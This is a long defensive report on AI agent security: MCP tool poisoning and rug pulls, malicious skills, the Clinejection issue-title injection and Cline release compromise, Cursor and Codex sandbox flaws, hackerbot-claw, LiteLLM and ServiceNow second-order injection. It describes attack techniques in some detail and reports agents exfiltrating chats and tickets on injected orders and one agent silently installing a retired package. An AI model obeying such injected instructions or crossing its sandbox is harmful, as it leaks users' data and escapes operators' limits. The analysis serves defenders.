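In an attack often called a "rug pull", the server presents a harmless tool description while the user decides whether to trust the server, then replaces the description after approval. An attacker can use the new description to introduce either poisoning or shadowing.

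In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) described how a change made after approval could poison a tool used by a finance department. The department's agent had access to the company's list of approved suppliers, its Outlook mail and an outside service that added details to invoices. Waxell's *Poisoned MCP Tool Descriptions Leak Agent Data* (2026) recounts that the company had approved the outside tool months earlier and that nothing required a new approval when its description changed. The new description included an instruction for the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices. When an employee next used the tool, the data went to an external server. Microsoft presents this as a pattern rather than a particular incident, but adds that the techniques appeared in 2026 against a growing range of company agents.

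### The WhatsApp demonstration

Six days after its first warning, Invariant Labs combined shadowing with a change after approval. In its *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the user's agent was connected to a trusted server that could read and send WhatsApp messages, and to a server that Invariant controlled, which offered a random fact of the day.

The user saw a harmless description of the fact tool and approved it. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description, and the client did not tell the user. The new description contained a false rule that WhatsApp messages had to go through a certain phone number, and that the agent had to attach any chats it had already read as proof of identity. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent used the trusted WhatsApp tool to send the chats to the attacker. WhatsApp's encryption did not protect the chats,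 because the attacker was the recipient.

The agent never called the fact tool, so a user who insisted on approving every call to it would have had nothing to approve. Sandboxing the hostile server would not have helped either, since it only supplied a description. In Microsoft's invoice example, the agent did call the poisoned tool, and someone inspecting the call might have noticed thirty invoices in it.

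The user could have stopped the WhatsApp leak only at the confirmation box for the trusted tool. The box showed an unfamiliar phone number and a message that seemed to contain only "Hi". The stolen chats were far to the right, out of view, and Cursor's design hid the scrollbar. A better-designed box would have made the theft easier to spot, and the Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to show users what a tool call contains. However, people who see many such boxes tend to stop reading them.

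Invariant Labs then repeated the attack without a hostile server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. This leaked the user's contacts but was slightly harder, because the instructions had to imitate the end of a message record. The researchers suggested that models may give tool descriptions more authority than tool results. Tool descriptions also help the attacker because they are already in the model's context when a conversation begins, whereas the EchoLeak email had no effect until a question retrieved it.

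Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) described a related attack the same month. The hostile description instructed the model to forward the whole conversation once the user typed a common phrase, such as "thank you". An attacker could also choose a trigger that appears only when the conversation contains something valuable, such as a password for another service.

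None of these demonstrations measured how often the attack works. MCPTox, a test set from August 2025, tested twenty agents with 1,312 malicious cases. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini, according to aicentral's *The Model Context Problem*. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports that the newer study of twelve frameworks found a rate of 22.9% when the frameworks added no defences.

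The lower figure may reflect a stricter test rather than safer agents. MCPTox counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the tool call the attacker wanted. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* checked whether the tool ran and whether a separate server received the stolen data. A 22.9% success rate is still high for an attacker whose server has many users.

### What Ox Security found in 542,207 components

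Ox Security, which sells software security tools, tried to measure how much of this material is in circulation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, agent skills, and packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code. Ox flagged some of them as suspicious, and several of its figures describe only the flagged components.

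| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 26% | Flagged agent skills |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 0% | Flagged agent skills |
| Ox could find a source owner | 70% | MCP servers |
| Ox could find a source owner | 93% | npm packages |
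| Runs on the publisher's own infrastructure | 67% | MCP servers |

The 22% is a share of the MCP servers Ox flagged, not of all MCP servers. If Ox had flagged one server in a hundred, 22% of those would be about one in 450 of all servers. The magazine does not give the number of flagged servers, so we can't work out what share of all servers is poisoned. Based on these figures, though, a scanner looking only for harmful code would miss part of the problem, especially in skills.

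Snyk, another security company, found at least one security flaw in 1,467 agent skills, or 36.82% of its sample, which implies a sample of about 4,000. These flaws included access keys written into the skill and other careless handling of passwords. Human reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads, which would be about 2% of the sample if each came from a different skill.

A missing owner leaves a customer with nobody to question when something goes wrong, though it is not evidence of malice. The 67% figure matters more for security. If a server runs on its publisher's computers, the customer cannot inspect the code. An Ox researcher notes in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) that the running code may differ completely from the code in the publisher's public repository. The same article examined 15,465 listed servers, which shared 5,095 host names. Six of those names were on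 expired domains that were open to registration for $4 to $12 a year. Anyone who registered one would receive requests from any agent still configured to use the old server.

### Agent skills

Skills carry a similar risk to tool descriptions, since the agent reads a skill's instructions and can run its scripts with permissions it already has. Ox found instructions to send data out in 44% of flagged skills. Skills can also deliver ordinary malware, even though they run no code on installation. The security company Acronis found more than 575 malicious skills for the agent OpenClaw, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). The skills were disguised as utilities and delivered password stealers and cryptocurrency miners. The agent presumably ran the harmful code after installation, as a step in the skill.

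Noma Security argues that skills are harder to monitor than MCP servers, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). The company reasons that an MCP call leaves a record of what the agent sent and received. A log can also show that an agent loaded a skill, but linking a later action to a particular instruction in the skill is mostly guesswork.

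Noma considers skills less exposed to silent changes because they are usually files that the user has to update by hand. But TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and added code to steal passwords in later updates. One family of these copies reached 1.7 million downloads.

### Ordinary software flaws in the same supply chain

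MCP software can also be dangerous without any hostile text reaching a model. CVE-2025-6514, disclosed in 2025 and rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity, was a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects local applications to remote MCP servers. It allowed an attacker to run code on a user's computer. When a user logged in, the program passed a web address from the server to the operating system without checking it properly, so a hostile server could send a command instead. A scan of tool descriptions would not have found this conventional software flaw, but installing the corrected version was enough to fix it.

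An MCP server can also become malicious through a normal update. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server researchers found in real use. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions, then added one line of code that sent data out.

It is sometimes unclear who should fix a flaw. In April 2026 Ox criticised MCP's official development kits for starting local servers by running a command from a settings file. Some products let users edit that setting through a web page, and Ox used this to run its own commands on the live services of six companies. The command ran even if no MCP server started. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability because a user has to approve the change to the file. That answer is reasonable for a program on someone's own laptop, but weaker for a shared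 web service, where the person who edits the setting may be a stranger to the company whose server runs the command.

### Pinned versions

Pinning means choosing an exact version of a program and refusing any other. A company that had pinned a clean version of postmark-mcp would not have received the harmful update. But pinning the fact server would not have prevented the WhatsApp leak, because the same version of that server supplied both descriptions.

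Pinning an MCP server to one version often protects less than users think, because the packages it depends on can still change. James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found a pinned server that had run with fifteen different sets of supporting packages in five weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026). The server's own version never changed, but the program that launched it kept fetching newer versions of those packages. An attacker who took over one of them for a few hours could have reached the server. Of 35 servers Corelight reviewed, 23 had recommended installation methods with this weakness.

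Corelight then froze five servers, along with every package they depend on. The servers started 457 times over two weeks, and no package changed. But frozen code also misses security fixes, so someone has to keep checking for flaws and issue new pins. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day.

The application also has to enforce the pin. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described a flaw in four major coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not verify that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make that request return different code. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, but it says only a change to the agents can fully fix the flaw.

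### Re-approval when a description changes

The client can catch a changed description by calculating a hash of each tool's name, description and schema when the user approves the tool. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The client recalculates the hash whenever the server sends its tool list and blocks the tool if the hash has changed. This would have caught both the WhatsApp switch and the new invoice description.

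The client can't rely on the server to announce a change. The Model Context Protocol specification says only that a server should, and an attacker would ignore that. A proposal to make servers publish a hash for every tool was still open in May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and the July specification does not list a hash among a tool's fields. But clients can calculate their own hashes. Alfred and Bob, of the small firm Workloft, built a daily scan that does this and also searches descriptions for suspicious instructions. It caught all 20 poisoned tools in their test and raised no false alarms on 42 real ones, but they had created the poisoned tools themselves.

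Comparing hashes cannot help if the first version was already malicious, so protection then depends on the original review. In Ox's study, 82% of the malicious MCP servers were malicious in the first version Ox saw, though that may not have been the first version released.

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines characters in tool descriptions that are invisible on the approval screen but still reach the model. A reviewer could read a description carefully and still approve instructions they couldn't see. Clients can address this by removing these characters or making them visible.

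### Signed descriptions

A digital signature shows who published a description and that nobody has altered it since. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) recommends requiring signed descriptions and schemas and verifying each server's identity. These checks would help with the expired domains that Ox found, because a new owner could take over a server's address but would not have the previous owner's signing key.

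A signature does not show that the publisher is honest. In the recent TamperedChef campaign, attackers set up US shell companies to obtain valid signing certificates for malicious applications. When an issuer revoked one certificate, they got another through a different company. Acronis described the campaign in the same report as the OpenClaw skills. TamperedChef did not involve MCP, but a hostile MCP publisher could sign a poisoned description just as easily.

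### Approved lists of servers

Microsoft advises companies to keep a list of approved MCP servers and to audit their tool descriptions, according to Itdaily's *Microsoft warns of fake MCP tool descriptions manipulating AI agents*. The list keeps out servers that nobody in the company has examined, which is useful because public marketplaces do little vetting. Ox Security submitted a malicious server to eleven marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review.

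The list has to apply to agents as well as employees. Glow Labs, part of a security company, studied sessions in which coding agents had installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers, some with serious flaws that nobody will fix. In 98% of those sessions, the server's name apparently came from the agent's training data (Help Net Security, *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, 2026). One agent looked up a package, received a warning that its owner had retired it, and installed it without telling the user. The list should also identify servers by something more reliable than their names, because MCP does not guarantee unique server names.

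Being listed proves only that a server or skill passed a check. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR built a harmless test skill that got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's account, reached 26,000 agents. The company in Microsoft's example had also approved the invoice tool.

### When the code runs on someone else's server

Suppose Mara's company approves an outside server that converts currencies. The company checks the publisher's signature, records a hash of the tool's description and blocks any change to that description. Later, the publisher, or someone who has broken into its systems, changes the code behind the tool. All the checks still pass because the name, description and signature are the same.

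The new code could keep a copy of every price that Mara's assistant sends for conversion. Mara's company would see the same requests and correct answers as before. The code could also return a converted price with instructions for the model attached. The company could detect this second attack if it logs tool results and someone examines them.

A company can avoid this problem by obtaining the code and running a frozen copy on its own machines, where it can also restrict the program's connections to the internet. This isn't always possible, because many tools connect to a service that only the publisher can run. In that case, the company can still control what the server receives and what else the agent can do in the same session. A currency converter needs only an amount and two currencies, so Mara's assistant doesn't need to send it the supplier's name. If the assistant uses the converter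 in a session without access to her mailbox, a poisoned answer can't make it leak her mail.

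## Coding agents and the compromise of Cline's release

A coding agent usually works through a shell, the text interface in which programmers type commands. The shell lets the agent install packages, run tests and delete files, and often gives it access to the internet and any keys stored on the machine. Much of the text the agent reads comes from strangers. On GitHub, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request), comment on one, or propose a change to the code in a pull request. All of these can carry an indirect prompt injection, and so can the files in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code. Some of those files are meant to instruct agents, such as CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses as guidance on how to work on the project.

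An agent like this has Willison's lethal trifecta almost by default, because a shell with an internet connection can send data anywhere. Some projects also run agents in their build systems, the automated jobs that test code and publish new versions. An attacker who hijacks an agent on a developer's laptop gets that developer's keys, but one who uses an agent in a build system to reach a popular tool's release credentials can run code on its users' machines. This is probably what happened in February 2026 to Cline, an open-source coding agent that had recently celebrated five million installations.

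### From an issue title to the release credentials

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a triage agent that read each new GitHub issue and wrote a first response. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, called workflows. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the issue's title became part of its prompt. The agent could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

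The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw before the end of the month. Khan's *Clinejection* describes an issue title that imitated an error message and asked the agent to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline, but on GitHub such an address can lead to code in someone else's copy of the repository. Installing a JavaScript package can run a script written by the package's author, so the attacker's code would run before the model could inspect it. Khan tested the attack on a duplicate of the repository, and Claude installed the package every time.

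The prompt injection ended there, and the rest of the attack path relied on ordinary flaws in the build system. The triage job could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code, and the only secret it could access directly was a key for using Claude. But all workflows on a project's main branch share a cache, which stores files to save time on later runs, and Cline's nightly release job loaded software packages from it.

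A workflow can't overwrite a cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one, but it could fill the cache with junk. Since 20 November 2025, GitHub had removed the least recently used entries as soon as a cache passed 10 GB, rather than once a day. An attacker could therefore force out the genuine packages and store malicious ones under the same names within minutes. The nightly job would load and run them at about 2 a.m. UTC, with access to the release credentials.

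Those credentials were for nightly test versions, but they also worked for regular releases. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's code editor extension issue tokens to a publisher, so one token covers everything the publisher offers. On npm, Cline used the same package for its nightly and regular versions.

Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes the same path and compares the arrangement to "giving every GitHub user shell access". Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that every technique in the attack was already well understood. The agent made the path easier to enter, because without it an outsider would have needed another way to run code in a job on the main branch, such as getting a change past a maintainer.

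### Disclosure and the release of 17 February

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, through GitHub and by email. Khan followed up on 8 January, wrote to Cline's chief executive on 18 January, and emailed again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

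The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token and found no unauthorised releases.

In fact Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version. The only substantive addition was an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent.

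Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and then revoked the right token. StepSecurity, which sells protection for build systems, estimated that the compromised version was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. The attacker did not reach Cline's editor extensions, which have far more users. The added script was benign, as Rizwan says, but the attacker could have used the same token to deliver a password stealer.

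The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was unclear who published the package or why. The evidence that the attacker came in through the triage agent is circumstantial. Khan found that Cline's nightly jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in odd ways typical of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had released earlier. Khan calls the triage agent the most obvious way in but does not claim to have proved that the attacker used it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* likewise says only that somebody "reportedly" exploited the agent.

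The attacker probably had the token before 9 February, without help from Khan's publication, because the odd failures came before it and Cline closed the route within half an hour of it. If so, Cline had about a month after Khan's first report to prevent the theft by fixing the flaw.

### Cursor's approved commands

Cline's triage agent could run any shell command. As a safeguard, products for individual developers usually ask the user before running each command. Because constant questions are tiresome, many also offer an allow-list of commands that run without asking.

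Cursor, the programming assistant that Invariant Labs used in its MCP tests, had a flaw in its allow-list. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* explains that versions before 2.3 did not apply the list to certain shell built-ins, which are commands that are part of the shell. Some of these change environment variables, the settings that programs read when they start. A variable can determine, for instance, where a program looks for its components or which helper program it opens. Injected text could therefore make the agent change a variable without approval and then run a trusted command that now did something different.

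*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) is the discoverers' account, from the security vendor Pillar. One example it gives of a trusted command is `git branch`, which developers commonly use to list a project's parallel versions. The attack worked even with an empty allow-list. Cursor would then ask the user to approve the second command, but the command would look familiar and harmless, so the user would have no reason to refuse. As with Mara's briefing, checking each step separately misses what an earlier step has changed.

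The flaw has a severity score of 7.2 (high). CISA's assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), dated 14 January, lists no exploitation but rates the technical impact of a successful attack as "total". Adding the missing built-ins to the check closes this gap. But what a command does also depends on things other than its name, such as its settings and the files it reads. An allow-list of command names doesn't check these, and an agent that can edit files can change many of them.

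### Codex's movable sandbox

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, relies on a sandbox that should let it write only inside the folder where the user started the session. Each command the model produces comes with a working directory, the folder where it should run. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, a bug in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could make Codex use this model-generated directory to set the sandbox's boundary. If the model named a folder elsewhere on the computer, that folder became writable.

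The bug allowed Codex to write files and run commands wherever its process had permission. The sandbox's separate block on network access still worked, so an attacker could not have sent data out directly. But a file planted outside the project might run later, when the user opens another program without that block.

The flaw has a severity score of 8.6. OpenAI fixed it in version 0.39.0 in September 2025 by basing the boundary on where the user started the session, regardless of the model's output. The NVD classifies the flaw as poor input validation and does not mention prompt injection. A model could have crossed the boundary by mistake or because injected text led it to. In the ReLeak attack, Microsoft's sandbox for Copilot had a related flaw that let programs inside it delete the settings that confined them.

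David C advised putting most security effort into the ordinary code around the model. The flaws in Cursor and Codex show that this code has bugs too. But OpenAI could fix the Codex bug completely by changing where one value came from, and no comparable fix exists for a model that follows instructions in an issue title.

### Where injection appeared in the hackerbot-claw attacks

Days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the build systems of open-source projects. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, StepSecurity's account, lists seven targets between 21 February and 2 March:

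| Repository | Way in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | A privileged job ran code from a pull request | The attacker stole a token with write access |
| Akri | A comment made a job run the attacker's script | The attacker's code ran |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | A shell command in a branch name | The attacker's code probably ran |
| Datadog's scanner for infrastructure code | Shell commands in file names | The attacker's code probably ran |
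| ambient-code/platform | Prompt injection in CLAUDE.md | Claude refused |
| Trivy | A privileged job ran code from a pull request | The attacker took over the repository |
| RustPython | A shell command in a branch name | The command started but failed |

How many of these count as successes depends on the standard of proof. Sharma's own totals range from four to six. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), a report by a Pillar researcher, confirms code execution in only three (Trivy, awesome-go and Akri). It calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous", which does not rule out a person directing it.

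Most of these attacks used old flaws in workflows. GitHub's `pull_request_target` trigger runs a job with the project's own permissions when an outsider proposes a change. That is useful for adding labels or comments, but if the job also runs the outsider's code, the outsider gets those permissions. In the attacks through branch and file names, a workflow pasted the name into a shell command, and the shell executed part of the name. This flaw is closely related to SQL injection and has the same kind of fix, which is to pass the name as a value instead of as part of the command. Datadog did so within nine hours, and also restricted who could start the job and reduced its permissions.

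None of the successful attacks began with prompt injection. The bot tried to get in that way at only one target, ambient-code/platform, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed pull requests. The bot's first pull request replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to deface the front page, commit the change and post a false approval. Claude refused and warned the maintainers. A second pull request disguised similar instructions as review guidelines, and Claude refused again.

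Sharma writes that Claude's detection was the only defence that held in the campaign, but also credits the limits on Claude's commands in the same workflow. The maintainers had allowed only four, for reading pull requests, listing issues and posting comments. These limits would have prevented the defacement even if Claude had obeyed the injected instructions. The project still depended on Claude's judgement to prevent the false approval, which needed only a comment.

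Claude's refusals here are consistent with Khan's tests, in which an earlier Claude model installed the attacker's package every time. Khan's text looked like a routine technical step, while the bot's first version asked for obvious vandalism, including a line announcing that a prompt injection had succeeded. Cato found the same with Copilot, which refused a blunt order but followed a disguised one.

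Prompt injection appeared again after the takeover of Trivy, Aqua Security's widely used vulnerability scanner. The bot stole an access token through a `pull_request_target` job and used it 19 minutes later to change the repository directly. The attacker then made the repository private, deleted years of releases, and published tampered versions of Trivy's editor extension. In a blog post on the takeover, Robert describes instructions in the extension aimed at AI agents on developers' computers. In one version, they directed the agent to write its findings into a report and upload it to a GitHub repository.

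Here an ordinary flaw let the attacker distribute an injection, the reverse of the order in Cline's case. The tampered extension was available for about 34 hours. Robert found no public repository with the name given in the instructions, so there is no visible sign that the attacker collected anything this way.

### LiteLLM was compromised twice without prompt injection

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets developers use many companies' models through one interface. It often runs where the API keys for all of those models are stored, which makes it a valuable target. Attackers got malicious versions of it onto PyPI in March and again in October 2026.

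The March attack came through the scanner Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that on 19 March a group called TeamPCP used one of Trivy's service accounts to publish a poisoned version. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace the compromise of Trivy to a `pull_request_target` workflow, the type of flaw that hackerbot-claw had used against the same project. This similarity does not establish that the same attacker was behind both attacks.

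LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy to check for vulnerabilities. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three mistakes that let the scanner reach the release credentials. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a known version, all its build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. On 24 March the attackers published LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords. These versions were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), or about three hours according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive stolen in this attack to 2,488 corporate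 domains.

No account of the March attack describes a model being misled. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Cory Michal, head of security at the software company AppOmni, called the attack a software supply-chain compromise and "not just an abuse of model behavior, prompt injection, or an application bug".

The October attack did involve an agent platform, but the attacker did not need to deceive an agent. On 27 May, LiteLLM staff accidentally published the master key to their experimental Agent Platform. They noticed and flagged it for revocation, but nobody revoked it. The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could open pull requests. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no limits on its use. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the attacker used the key on 10 October to extract the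 token, gained access to every repository, and then stole two engineers' tokens.

LiteLLM had required approval from an account locked to a particular device before publishing a release. That same week, it had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. On 21 October the attacker used one stolen token to start the release and the other to approve it. Version 1.107.0 was downloaded about 49,000 times in under two hours. Its malware ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM, and looked for credentials, including the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor.

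### Narrower tokens and separate release jobs

The projects have made similar repairs, mostly to limit what an attacker gains after getting in.

Tokens with fewer permissions would have limited several of these attacks. Cline's nightly token could publish regular releases, awesome-go's quality check ran with permission to change code, and LiteLLM's agents used an owner's token to open pull requests. Khan recommends publishing nightly versions under a separate name, using credentials that work only for that name. Cline has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens. GitHub now confirms the identity of each release job when it runs, and npm accepts the package on that basis, so there is no permanent token for an attacker to steal.

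Jobs that read text from the public should have no secrets and, if possible, no shell. Cline removed its triage agent and says any replacement will be limited to reading. Khan would also allow the few GitHub commands that triage needs. But Cline's triage job already had almost no secrets, and the attacker went through the shared cache. Isolation therefore has to cover everything that a later, more privileged job will load.

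That is the reason for separating the release process from other jobs. Cline no longer uses the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. After March, LiteLLM decided to run its tests, security scans and release publishing in separate environments, so that a poisoned scanner could not read the publishing passwords. StepSecurity also recommends, and sells, a tool that lets build jobs connect only to approved addresses. It would have interrupted the hackerbot-claw attacks that fetched their code from one outside site. It would do less against the method in the Trivy extension, which sent its report to GitHub, because build jobs on GitHub have to connect to GitHub anyway.

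Cline's releases now also carry an attestation, a signed record of the source code and the job that produced each one. The package of 17 February would have lacked an attestation, and a user who checked could have rejected the update. An attestation offers less protection if the attacker controls the release process. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version in October, despite the hardening done since March.

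Both projects also believed they had dealt with a leaked credential, but it still worked. Cline had looked at a management page, and LiteLLM had put the key on a list. Cline now requires staff to test the old credential itself to confirm that it fails.

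## Workplace and shop assistants that pass tasks to other agents

Cline's developers say any replacement for their triage agent will have read-only access. That limit protects a project only if the agent can't pass write tasks to another agent. Some workplace products encourage such handoffs. An agent that lacks a tool finds another agent that has it and passes on part of the job, so an attacker who misleads the first agent can also reach the second one's tools.

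ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to handle internal requests, such as laptop repairs or accounts for new employees. Each request becomes a record called a ticket, and ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can read tickets and act on them. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security for business software, published tests in which a user with few rights got two of these agents to reveal a ticket the user had no permission to open.

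### From an ordinary user's ticket to an administrator's rights

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, deployed two agents that come with the product. One reads tickets and summarises them. The other manages records, which means it can read, create and update tickets. Only an administrator could use the channel where Costello put them. Costello also created an ordinary account that could file tickets but not read anyone else's. The attack then went as follows:

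1. The ordinary user files a ticket. Its description tells any agent reading it that the job requires copying text from a certain confidential ticket, and that other agents may help.
2. The administrator asks the first agent to categorise the new ticket. The agent runs with the administrator's rights and treats the copying as part of its task.
3. The agent has no tool for changing tickets. A component called the Orchestrator looks for an agent that does, and finds the record manager.
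4. The record manager also runs with the administrator's rights. It reads the confidential ticket and copies the text into the ordinary user's ticket.
5. The ordinary user opens their own ticket and reads the confidential text.

Agent discovery, the feature that lets agents find each other, gave the attacker access to the tool for changing records. The task ran with the administrator's rights because the administrator had started it. When the record manager opened the confidential ticket, ServiceNow confirmed that the administrator could read it but did not check who had written the instruction.

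Costello calls this second-order prompt injection. The name echoes second-order SQL injection, in which a database stores hostile text that does nothing until another part of the program uses it. Second-order prompt injection is a form of indirect injection in which hostile text stored in a record has no effect until someone with more rights has an agent read it.

The stolen text never left ServiceNow, so closing routes to outside servers, as Microsoft did with Copilot, would not have stopped this attack. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give the attacker's account the administrator role and, on a system set up to send email, to email out the contents of records. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Costello gives no success rates, so we don't know how often the protection fails.

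### The settings that let agents recruit each other

Costello traced the attack to a few settings. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* confirms the default for the last setting in this table.

| Setting | Default in late 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Both available models support discovery | An agent can look for help |
| Team | Agents in the same channel share a team | The Orchestrator can choose any of them |
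| Discoverability | On for each published agent | Other agents on the team can find it |
| Identity | The agent runs as the user who starts it | A helper agent gets that user's rights too |
| Override of approvals | Off | Turning it on lets tools run without the approval they would otherwise need |

These defaults matter only once a customer starts using the agents. According to ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management*, an administrator has to copy a ready-made workflow and activate it, along with its agents, before they can run autonomously. But an administrator who publishes two agents to the same channel may not realise that this lets them work together.

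ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. Each setting is reasonable on its own, since customers might want discovery, and running an agent as its user normally stops that user from gaining extra access. Together, though, they let an ordinary user read a ticket that ServiceNow's access rules were supposed to keep private, which is harder to justify. Because ServiceNow treats this as a configuration issue, each customer has to fix it themselves, whereas Microsoft fixed Copilot for everyone.

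AppOmni advises customers to put any tool that changes records or sends email in supervised mode, where a person approves each action, and to leave the override off. In Costello's test, an administrator who had asked only for a category would have seen a request to rewrite a ticket, which should look odd to anyone who reads it. AppOmni also recommends splitting agents into teams that each do one job. Splitting them doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it gives up much of the flexibility that discovery offers. Finally, AppOmni suggests monitoring for tools that don't fit the original request, and that same month it launched a product that monitors ServiceNow agents (AppOmni, 2025).

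That advice leaves out role masking, which ServiceNow's documentation already covered in November 2025. A role is a bundle of permissions, and a mask limits an agent to the roles on an approved list, even if its user has more. According to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, an agent called by a workflow starts with the roles left after the workflow's mask is applied, and its own mask can only remove more. ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* now requires masking for agents that run as their user, although customers can override it.

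Masking would probably have stopped only some of Costello's attacks. A sensible mask would remove a record manager's right to appoint administrators, which its job doesn't require. But a record manager has to read and update tickets, and those permissions were enough to copy the confidential ticket.

Access control lists determine who may call an agent, but ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* stresses that they do not limit what the agent does once it is running. New ServiceNow installations now refuse access to any agent without such a list, and customers could easily mistake this control for a solution. The administrator in Costello's test was entitled to call both agents, so the lists would not have blocked those calls. The same document says an agent can run under a fixed identity instead of its user's. This would help if the identity had few rights, but in ServiceNow's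 example it has more rights than the caller, which would give an ordinary user a new way to use those extra rights.

Nobody has reported a real attack of this kind on ServiceNow. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists Costello's work as risk research rather than an incident. It also found no third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents.

### Five stages in a retailer's shopping assistant

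A shopping assistant is open to the public, so an attacker doesn't need an account inside the company. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes tests that Rein Security ran in March 2026 on the assistant of a large retailer, left unnamed for legal reasons. Rein ran the retailer's Android app on a simulated phone and decrypted the traffic. The app sent requests to the retailer's backend servers, which passed them to a cloud provider's AI search service.

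| Stage | What Rein reported | Type of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The product comparison feature fetched outside content that an attacker could control | Indirect prompt injection |
| 2 | Text typed into the ordinary search field avoided the filter that kept the chat to shopping | Conventional: inconsistent checks on input |
| 3 | The assistant disclosed internal instructions and details of its tools | Disclosure through the model |
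| 4 | A crafted input ran code in the agent's backend | Conventional code execution, reached through the model |
| 5 | The app's traffic contained keys for Google Maps | Conventional: exposed keys |

The evidence is strongest for the stages that Rein could observe directly. Rein saw that the assistant lists the websites it used for an answer, that the search field and the chat treated input differently, and that the keys were visible in the traffic.

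The third and fourth stages need more proof, because a model can generate a plausible but false set of instructions, or output for a command that never ran. A connection from the retailer's backend to a server controlled by Rein would be much better evidence of code execution, but SecurityInfoWatch mentions none and attributes the result to the researchers' own account. Many agents, including Copilot, have a sandbox for running code, so even if the code did run, it may have run there as a normal function. Rein said it modified no production systems and accessed no data beyond its own test session, so any claim that an attacker could have reached customers' records or orders would be an inference.

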